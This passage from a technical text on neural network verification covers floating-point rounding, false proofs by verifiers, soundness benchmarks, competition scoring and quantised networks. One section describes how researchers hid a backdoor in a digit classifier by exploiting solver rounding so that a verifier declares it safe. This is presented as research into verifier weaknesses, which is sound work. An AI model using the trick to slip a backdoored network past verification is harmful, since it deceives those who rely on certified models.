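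The order of operations also affects the result. In either format, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1, because the large numbers cancel before the program adds the 1.

A neuron often adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the network's mathematical description does not fix their order. A simple program adds them one after another, while a graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum into parts, computes the parts in parallel and adds the results. The split depends on the chip, the software library and the batch size (the number of images processed at once), and on some systems it varies between runs. *TAO* (2025) lists further causes, such as software that merges several operations into one, and notes that removing the variation slows the computation and takes engineering work.

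Szász and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a digit classifier whose answers depend on the result of one such sum. They ran the same weights on the same test images in eight environments.

| Library and hardware | Accuracy, one image at a time | Accuracy, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
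| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

This network was designed to be sensitive to the order of arithmetic operations. In an ordinary network, changing the order usually affects only the last few digits of the scores.

### Counterexamples to proved inputs

Rounding error can change the answer when the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in two networks they had trained to withstand attacks, one for classifying handwritten digits and one for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. They used the verifier MIPVerify, which applies the exact method with a 0-or-1 switch for each ReLU. It proved robustness for 94.63% of the digits at ε = 0.1 and for 44.73% of the photographs at ε = 2/255.

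They took 32 proved images from each collection and searched for counterexamples in three steps:

1. They darkened the image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Lowering the brightness factor by another ten-millionth made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the image in the perturbation set with the smallest margin, which was now usually very small.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that image and kept those that lowered the margin computed by the deployed program.

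Borderline images like these exist for almost any network. Suppose a network is robust at one image and gives a different answer at another. As the first image gradually turns into the second, the smallest margin over the perturbation set changes continuously from positive to negative, so it takes arbitrarily small positive values along the way.

Jia and Rinard tried the search on 320 cases, using five ways of computing the network's layers in PyTorch. They found counterexamples in 82, 16 for digits and 66 for photographs. Of the 82, 32 came from Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others. Where the search failed, the margin was still too large, for example because the verifier had timed out in the second step.

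Each of the 82 images lies within ε of an image that MIPVerify had declared robust, yet the deployed program classifies it differently. The rate of 82 out of 320 can't be generalized to all proved images, because the researchers had first moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. MIPVerify's solver also uses floating point, so some of the errors may be in the proof rather than the deployed network.

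Jia and Rinard reject the idea of compensating for floating-point error by verifying a slightly larger set than necessary, such as by proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999. They argue that no existing exact verifier that computed in floating point could guarantee that the margin was large enough, and that some networks have much larger errors than others.

### Bounding the exact output and the deployed output

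Some verifiers do allow for rounding, but mainly for the rounding in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output even though the verifier computes in floating point. A practically sound verifier has bounds that contain every output the deployed network can produce. Let R(x) be the set of margins that the program might compute for the input x, one for each possible order of operations. The requirement is then

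for all representable x in the perturbation set and all m in R(x): m > 0.

Running the verifier with unlimited precision would not help, because it would only bound the network's exact output more accurately, and the deployed program computes a floating-point output instead.

Interval analysis can be sound for exact arithmetic without being sound for the floating-point program that runs the network. At each addition, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the sum computed by a program that adds the terms in the same order, because the program's rounded result lies between the two limits at every step. If the program adds them in a different order, the interval may not contain its result.

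In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum of 1, 1 and 2²⁴ depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 2 and then 2²⁴ + 2. Neither step needs rounding, so its interval contains only 2²⁴ + 2. A program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately gets 2²⁴, which is outside the interval, because each addition rounds back to 2²⁴.

Interval analysis is therefore safe if it follows the order that the program uses. A lower limit is also safe if the verifier uses the possible order that gives the lowest result, and an upper limit is safe if it uses the order that gives the highest.

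Finding these orders is difficult. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and sorting them first does not solve the problem. Starting with the largest number gave the lowest result in the example above, but with 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2²⁴ + 6, while starting with the smallest gives only 2²⁴ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, like a closely related one.

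More precise verifiers have the same weakness. For a plain sum of constants, linear relaxations such as CROWN reduce to interval analysis. Some tools widen each interval to allow for rounding, which is enough for the example with two ones but not for one with nine. If the verifier adds the nine ones first, its lower limit stays above 2²⁴, but a program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones in turn loses all nine to rounding.

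### Ten verifier configurations

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues built several versions of the digit classifier. Each contains a sum with a fixed exact value, and the classifier's answers change if the computed value differs from the exact one in a particular way. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic, and another had the opposite pattern. In three more versions, the answers depend on the order in which the terms of the sum are added.

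They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would certify none of them, because some way of running the network changes its answers.

| What changes the answers | Certified no images | Certified some images |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 10 |
| Order, easiest sum | 10 | 0 |
| Order, harder sum | 4 | 6 |
| Order, hardest sum | 0 | 10 |

The hardest sum adds 512 ones to a very large number and then subtracts that number. The exact result is 512, but a program that starts with the large number loses all the ones to rounding and gets 0. Interval analysis covers the 0 only if it adds the large number first or second, so a verifier that uses another order will miss it. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder sum to luck, because their theory shows those verifiers offer no guarantee.

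The verifiers missed that the hardest sum could be added in an order that changed the answers, but none of the eight environments added it in such an order. The precision result is a more immediate concern, because nine of the ten configurations computed in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas PyTorch normally runs networks in 32-bit.

### Whether ordinary networks are affected

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the objection that nobody would train a network like these by accident, using ordinary networks for digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. An existing certifier had certified these networks as robust using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change. The certifier works in exact arithmetic, and its developers had formally verified it.

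Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, but their slack does not always absorb rounding errors. When Murray allowed any 32-bit input and any radius, a search found counterexamples for all three networks, at Euclidean distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. These distances are far too small to matter in practice. The search found no counterexample to any certificate at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, with real test images and changes in whole brightness steps.

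Murray also altered the networks so that large internal numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. The changes lowered the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search then refuted 24 certificates for digits (0.25% of the certified images), 204 for clothing (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers could be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

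The size of the margin, meaning the difference between two scores, explains the difference in outcomes. If rounding shifts each score by at most e, it shifts the margin by at most 2e, so it can't change the sign of a margin above 2e. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) applies this rule to networks with fewer bits. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, the search succeeded in all 35 cases in which the deployed program's margin, before the random changes, was below 0.00000083. The largest margin at which it succeeded was 0.00032. If an image's margin had been 0.01 or more throughout its perturbation set, it would have been far too large for the search to succeed.

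This threshold applies only to those networks, because e grows with the size of the numbers inside a network. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the margins look safer, but it also multiplies the errors.

A loose verifier such as CROWN gives some extra protection. It proved robustness for 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digits but for none of the darkened, borderline ones. Jia and Rinard still built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong under all five ways of running the network.

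Rounding can also affect properties that allow no margin for error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function commonly used in neural networks that computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic its value always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. Some properties in Collins Aerospace's benchmark require an estimate to move in the right direction as a measurement rises, and even a tiny reversal like this would violate them.

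Rounding is a minor concern compared with shadows and stickers when a network comes from a trusted developer, runs in 32-bit arithmetic, and classifies images by comfortable margins. It is a greater concern for someone approving a network from an unknown supplier, because the supplier can choose weights that make the rounding errors large.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray also developed a certificate for the deployed network. It requires, for every rival class,

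margin(x) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here margin(x) is the program's computed difference between the chosen class's score and the rival's, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact difference. E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The exact margin at x is at least margin(x) − E₁. At any other input within ε, the exact margin is lower by at most L·ε, and the computed margin is at most E₂ below the exact one. A single Lipschitz constant for the program would not work, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

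The error limits come from a calculation that goes through the network layer by layer. If D is the largest possible error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most

αD + β,

where α is the most the layer can magnify an existing error and β is the most its own rounding can add.

The calculation does not depend on the order of addition. For a sum of n products, it allows an error of (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, with u = 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic (plus a tiny amount for numbers near zero). For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴, this comes to about 3, which covers the loss of 2 that interval analysis missed. But the allowance is often far larger than the actual error. Murray reduces the allowance by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring some of the quantities involved.

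The table gives certified accuracy for six networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Data | Exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
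| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 19 points, by far the most. The size of the network is not the cause, because the network for 62 classes of characters has the same design and loses less than one point. The allowance for rounding grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 combines large inputs with a small ε. Most of the lost points are probably due to caution rather than false certificates, since Murray's search had refuted none of this network's exact-arithmetic certificates at the usual radius.

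With the allowance, the method loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It also certifies nothing at the usual radii for the networks with altered weights, so it rejects all the false certificates along with any correct ones.

ERAN, an earlier tool, also allows for rounding. Murray compared the two tools on five image networks, using a version of ERAN that undercounts rounding errors. That version kept 99.6% of its exact-arithmetic certified accuracy on the digit network, but only 1.3% to 70.0% on the other four. Murray classes ERAN as sound for floating point, yet its DeepPoly method was among those that missed the hardest ordering case in Szász and colleagues' test.

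A proof checker has verified the theory behind Murray's method, but not the Python program that issues the certificates. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory also assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way, which may not be true of merged operations or special-purpose chips.

Developers can also keep the deployment environment fixed. If the program always adds in the same order, and the verifier follows that order and the same rounding rules, interval bounds are practically sound. The developers then lose the speed of flexible ordering and have to check the proof again whenever a new library or batch size changes the order.

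### Verifying the program's code

A network's code specifies the number format and the order of operations, so a verifier can analyse the code itself. Manino and colleagues wrote networks and parts of networks as C programs. They gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems, with up to 15 minutes of processor time for each. The property being checked holds in 450 problems and fails in the other 462.

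| Tool | Correct results | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 225 wrong results, 215 were false alarms, in which a tool reported a fault that did not exist. False alarms waste time, but they don't make a network look safer than it is. The other ten were false proofs, all from PeSCo. It reported only 34 proofs, so about three in ten were wrong.

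Many false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, because the C standard does not specify exactly how to round their results. When the researchers supplied code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no errors on the affected problems.

A tool's record can also change from one version to the next. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, made no errors in the main test. Its 2022 and 2023 versions had produced many false proofs because of a programming mistake that nobody noticed until an earlier version of this benchmark appeared. The number of wrong results then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but made ten errors, while the 2026 version solved only 114 but made none.

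Code-level verification also scales poorly. On average, the tools correctly solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% of those in each category of complete networks. None solved any of the 35 problems about networks that predict how physical systems evolve. The largest network in the benchmark had 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably handle even much smaller ones.

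Neural network verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 properties from the annual verification competition. For 206 of these properties, at least one counterexample also worked on the network's C translation. This suggests that exact and floating-point behaviour usually agree in ordinary networks, although it tests counterexamples and not proofs.

### Networks with fewer bits

Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem, because adding integers is exact in any order as long as no result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Many devices already run quantised networks, which use integers with few bits to save memory and power.

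Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every weight is a multiple of s and every intermediate value is a multiple of t, any exact sum of their products is a multiple of s·t. As long as the error in the computed sum is less than half of s·t, a program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple of s·t.

Quantising a network changes its weights, so a proof about the original may not apply to the quantised network. In the small network from the start, let the constant score c be 0.85. The smallest margin for inputs between −0.4 and 0.6 is then 0.85 − 0.8 = 0.05, and the network is robust. If the conversion rounds every stored constant to the nearest quarter, c becomes 0.75. The margin at −0.4 falls to −0.05, and the network is no longer robust.

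Larger networks can fail in the same way. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which networks with proved robustness became vulnerable to attacks after quantisation. According to *QVIP* (2022), a quantised network can also be robust where the original is not. Both papers therefore verify the quantised network directly.

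*Certified but Private* (2026) uses cryptography to prove that a robustness calculation succeeded, without revealing the network. The calculation uses quantised numbers, but the correctness of its method assumes exact arithmetic. In tests, its bounds differed from those of an ordinary calculation by less than 10%, but the paper states that it has not shown that an accepted proof means the quantised network is robust.

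One way to extend a robustness proof to the quantised network is to bound how much its scores can differ from the original network's. *QEBVerif* (2022) proves such bounds. If quantisation changes each score by at most e throughout the perturbation set, and the original margin is always above 2e, the quantised network is robust too. *CEG4N* (2022) looks for the smallest number of bits that preserves the original network's answers. It proposes a number of bits for each layer, checks whether the two networks always agree and, if they don't, uses the counterexample to choose again.

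*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* describes a method that needs less computation and uses both networks. It runs the quantised network first and passes an input to the original only if the two highest scores are close. Passing on a quarter of the inputs recovered 85% to 93% of the ordinary accuracy lost to quantisation, but a proof of robustness would have to cover both networks and the rule for switching between them.

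Direct verification has also progressed. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) expresses the integer network as an integer linear program, which gives a sound and complete method for networks quantised with PyTorch. Lechner and colleagues train networks with interval bounds that follow the integer arithmetic, then verify them on a GPU.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that verifying quantised networks is NP-complete, the same as in exact arithmetic, for a fixed number format and the linear specifications that most neural network verifiers use. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had proved the problem PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer trace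 that earlier result to the specification language it assumes, which can describe individual bits.

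## Verification tools tested on problems with known answers

In 2023 the annual verification competition included 200 problems about vision transformers. The verifier Marabou reported proving all of them, and no other tool could show any of these proofs wrong. Zhou and colleagues write that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

A false proof is much harder to notice than a false counterexample. A counterexample is a single input, so anyone can check it by running the network. A verifier that claims a proof usually outputs only the word "proved", with nothing to check, so someone has to find a counterexample to refute it. If attacks and other verifiers all fail to find one, nobody knows the right answer. False proofs are therefore least likely to be noticed on the hardest problems, where a better verifier would be most useful.

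The transformer benchmark made detection especially unlikely because its designers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded. According to Ladner and colleagues, the same team kept problems with known counterexamples in its CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the total, to expose unsound tools.

### Rounding inside a verifier's solver

Exact verifiers often use a general-purpose solver for the hard part of the work. MIPVerify, the verifier that Jia and Rinard used, relies on one that computes in 64-bit floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network to exploit the solver's floating-point arithmetic.

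Their network has one input between 0 and 1 and two possible answers. The largest value of one of its neurons is

ω − ω + 1,

where ω is a huge number that the designer chooses. In exact arithmetic this is 1. But if a solver computes ω + 1 − ω and ω is 2⁵⁴ or more, rounding swallows the 1 and the result is 0. The neuron then seems never to switch on, and every input seems to get the same answer.

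The researchers used MIPVerify to check whether any input in the range gets a different answer from the one at x = 0.75. They tested 8,500 versions of the network, combining 17 values of ω with 500 settings for another weight, and ran each with three solvers. Such inputs exist, but all three solvers ruled them out every time.

These proofs are false even for the network in exact arithmetic, so the error is in the verifier and not just in the step from exact arithmetic to the deployed program. The network's designer can make the deployed program add the numbers in a safe order, but the verifier's developers have much less control because commercial solvers rearrange a problem in ways their makers keep secret.

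A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers whose weights multiply to the same number. The typical weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. MIPVerify still gave a false proof every time ω was above 2⁵⁴. At exactly 2⁵⁴, all three solvers failed on 92% to 99% of the networks.

The same trick can hide a backdoor. The researchers attached their network to a classifier of handwritten digits and made the trigger a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every image in the collection, so ordinary tests never set off the backdoor. A verifier should find it whenever the perturbation set lets the pixel exceed 0.05, but the rounding error hides it. Anyone who knows the trigger can make the network give whatever answer its designer chose.

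Zombori and colleagues suggest a simple defence of adding a tiny random change to every weight before verification. The two large numbers then no longer cancel, so the trick fails. But they expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and this defence may not stop them.

### Planted counterexamples

To catch false proofs, testers need properties they know to be false. SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, has 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples.

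A planted counterexample is of little use if it is easy to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if the attack succeeds, the part of the program that constructs proofs never runs. The researchers therefore had to hide the counterexamples:

1. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and gave each a random label. For half of the inputs, they chose a point near a corner of the perturbation set and assigned it the wrong class.
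2. They trained the network to give the wrong answer at that point and the right answer at every other point that an attack could find. The training stopped pushing once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find.
3. They attacked the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a collection of other attacks. If any attack found a counterexample, they dropped that problem from the planted set.

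The inputs without a planted counterexample stayed in the benchmark, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

The resulting networks resemble the notched network from the discussion of CLEVER. In two of them, the researchers measured the distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified input. It averaged 0.00026 in the network whose perturbation set allowed changes of 0.5, and 0.00073 in the one whose set allowed changes of 0.2.

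Three of the four tools tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran in two modes, one that splits the problem by ReLU and one by input. The table gives the number of planted counterexamples on which each tool reported a proof.

| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN, by ReLU / by input | NeuralSAT, by ReLU / by input | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
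| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Smooth curve (tanh) in place of ReLU | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

Zhou and colleagues report percentages, and one of their 100% figures comes from a single planted counterexample. Marabou's failures are better established, because it gave 29 false proofs out of a possible 30 on three networks. The fourth tool, PyRAT, and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

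On the other 21 networks, no tool gave a false proof. This is only moderately reassuring, because each tool had 100 seconds per problem, and a tool that runs out of time can't give a false proof. The benchmark also reveals only bugs that its own networks trigger.

### A bug in a pooling layer

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. The two are often equal, so the windows sit side by side without overlapping.

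Both tools compute their bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the stride and the kernel size were always equal. When they differed, the library gave wrong bounds without warning.

Such an assumption can produce a false proof. Suppose a layer averages pixels in a row of four, with a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 1. The second window covers the second and third pixels, but code that assumes a stride of 2 would average the third and fourth instead. If the second pixel can vary from 0 to 1 and the third and fourth are fixed at 1, the true average ranges from 0.5 to 1, but the code calculates that it is always 1. If the network's answer is right only when this average is above 0.7, the verifier reports a proof even though counterexamples exist.

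Two verifiers that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The competition normally checks tools against each other, and here α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs.

The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Nobody has identified the exact cause of Marabou's errors, but its developers suspect they come from the way it interacts with part of Gurobi, a commercial solver.

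### Networks that are robust by construction

Verifiers can also understate robustness, by reporting a counterexample that does not exist or by failing to prove a property that holds. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, from May 2026, introduces VeriStress-GT, a set of methods for building networks whose robustness follows from their design.

One method makes the network ignore its input within the perturbation set. The function

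t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

equals t for every x between α and β. If the perturbation set lies in that range and this function comes first, everything after it receives the constant t. The rest of the network can be as large and complicated as the tester likes, and its answer still can't change.

Another method uses pairs of ReLUs, such as ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). The larger of the two is always at least 0.1, because their inputs add up to 0.2. But when x ranges from −1 to 1, each ReLU can be zero, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a lower bound of 0 for each and can't prove that the larger one is positive. Adding more pairs makes the problem harder without changing the right answer.

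A third method finds the exact distance to the nearest counterexample and sets ε just below it. In the small network from the start, with c = 0.7, that distance is 0.45. With ε = 0.4499, the lowest margin is 0.0002, so the network is robust. A verifier that treats any margin below 0.001 as zero would wrongly report a counterexample. Tests with ε close to the exact distance did produce false alarms.

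The right answers for this third method are less certain than the others, because they come from the same kind of solver that Zombori and colleagues caused to give wrong answers. A small rounding error could change the answer when ε is extremely close to the limit, although these networks are not designed to make the solver fail.

The published set has 225 problems, and the property holds in all of them. A program that always answered "proved" would get a perfect score, so these problems can't reveal false proofs. A separate test exposed a bug, since corrected, that had led a popular verifier to report false proofs.

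SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark, includes both kinds of problem. Its designer starts with 100 logical formulas made up of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Only half of the formulas can be made true by choosing the right values for the variables. The designer then turns each formula into a network whose inputs stand for the variables. One output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and another rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula can be made true.

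In 2026, four tools gave the right answer on all 100 problems. But the networks in those problems have a single hidden layer and no pooling, so they could not have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA.

### What the competition rewards

For each problem in the 2026 competition, a tool gets 10 points for a correct result, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time or answers "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring for the year before. When tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that reported a proof loses points.

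The penalty looks severe, but a false proof costs nothing unless somebody finds a counterexample. Suppose a tool reports a proof, and p is the probability that the proof is false and that another tool refutes it. The expected score is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which is positive as long as p is below 6.25%. On a benchmark where counterexamples are extremely hard to find, p is close to zero even for a tool that guesses.

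The vision transformer benchmark from 2023 was still in use in 2026, and again one tool reported a proof for all 200 problems, this time ACT, from the University of New South Wales. α,β-CROWN reported the next most, 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT received the full score, and Ladner and colleagues do not comment on the result.

ACT's lead on transformers is surprising, because on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 problems while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may be better at transformers, and it includes a check that compares its bounds with sample runs of the network, which can catch some errors. But the competition offers no way to tell whether the extra transformer proofs are right, and a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which has at least 45 violated properties among its 60 problems, such a program would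 have lost thousands of points.

Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and answers "proved" if none of them violates the property. These answers are not proofs, and its developer openly describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition awards points for correct answers even if the reasoning behind them is invalid. It gave SobolBox credit for 204 of these answers and penalised it twice.

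### Counterexamples that almost work

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the specification's rules by no more than a small tolerance, and accepting them could change the correct answer to a problem.

In the small network, let c = 0.80005. The lowest margin between −0.4 and 0.6 is then 0.00005, so the network is robust. But if the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool can submit x = −0.4001, where the margin is −0.00015. A proof of robustness and this counterexample would both count as correct.

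In 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance on inputs, so x = −0.4001 would no longer count. They run the network on each submitted input in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof that the property holds. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses points.

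The new rule stops a near-counterexample from counting against a correct proof, but two tools can still earn points for contradictory answers. In the example, one tool could prove the property and another could submit x = −0.4, where the margin of 0.00005 is within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organisers' own run of the network also uses floating point, so whether a borderline counterexample counts could depend on the computing environment.

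### Reading the table of errors

The 2026 report lists the number of incorrect results for each tool. These numbers include missing counterexamples, where a tool reported that a property fails but did not supply a valid input to show it, so they are not counts of false proofs.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where most occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP |
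| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on sheared digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate, an early prototype, has by far the most errors, but probably few or none were false proofs. Its developer explains that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. The safeNLP results fit this explanation. Other tools found valid counterexamples for 662 of those problems, and Agate received 661 penalties. It was apparently right that the properties fail but submitted invalid counterexamples.

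NeuralSAT's 94 errors are harder to interpret. Eight were on SoundnessBench, all on problems for which another tool found a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT may have reported false proofs there or submitted counterexamples that failed the check, but the published totals don't distinguish between the two.

α,β-CROWN's single error was probably a rejected counterexample. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool refutes it, and no tool produced a valid counterexample for that problem. Without this error, α,β-CROWN would have placed first on SoundnessBench. It solved 59 of the 60 problems, but the 150-point penalty reduced its score from 590 to 440. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no errors, so it scored 530.

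Vibecheck does not appear in the table. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and AI wrote most of the program. Vibecheck came second overall, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and received credit for 1,947 proofs in the main part of the competition.

The best evidence that Vibecheck is sound comes from problems with known answers. It answered all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly, and on SoundnessBench no other tool could refute any proof it reported. For many of its other proofs, the absence of known errors shows only that nobody found a counterexample.

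### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can remove much of this uncertainty by recording its proof in a form that a simpler program can check. For the small network with c = 1, the proof starts by assuming that some x between −0.4 and 0.6 is a counterexample, so its margin is zero or less. It then splits the problem at x = 0 and derives a contradiction on each side.

To the left of zero, the margin is 1 + 2x. A counterexample would have to satisfy

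1 + 2x ≤ 0 and −x − 0.4 ≤ 0.

Multiplying the second inequality by 2 and adding it to the first gives 0.2 ≤ 0, which is impossible. To the right of zero, the conditions are 1 − x ≤ 0 and x − 0.6 ≤ 0, and adding them gives 0.4 ≤ 0.

The proof consists of the split at zero and two pairs of multipliers, (1, 2) and (1, 1). A checker has to confirm that the two sides cover every x, then multiply and add. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. With c = 0.7, the left side would give −0.1 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction, and no other multipliers would produce one.

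This protects against rounding in the solver. If the solver returns 1.999 instead of 2, adding the inequalities leaves 0.2004 + 0.001x ≤ 0. Since x is at least −0.4, the left-hand side is at least 0.2, so there is still a contradiction. A checker that uses exact fractions can confirm this. When the solvers gave wrong answers on Zombori and colleagues' network, no valid multipliers existed, so a checker would have rejected any that the solvers supplied.

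Proofs get larger as the verifier splits the problem into more pieces. Each piece needs its own multipliers, up to one for every inequality that describes the network. A proof with a million pieces and 10,000 inequalities could require ten billion multipliers, although many may be zero. Computing with exact fractions is also slower than computing with floating-point numbers, and developers have to change the verifier so that it records the steps behind each result. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

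A checked proof still depends on the inequalities being correct. If a verifier misreads the stride of a pooling layer and writes inequalities for the wrong windows, the checker may accept a valid proof about a different network. The checker can avoid this by building the inequalities directly from the network file, but then it has to read the file correctly. The specification also has to describe the input changes that matter.

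Another approach is to prove once that the certifier is correct. Its developers prove, and a proof checker confirms, that whenever the program certifies an input at radius ε, no change to the input within ε can alter the network's answer. Individual certificates then need no separate proof. Most of the work comes during development, though every later change to the program may require changes to its proof. This approach is most practical for simple methods, such as multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of a network's layers.

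Users of such a certifier still have to trust the proof checker, the software that turns the program into machine instructions, and the statement of the theorem. For example, the theorem behind the certifier that Murray tested covered only exact arithmetic.
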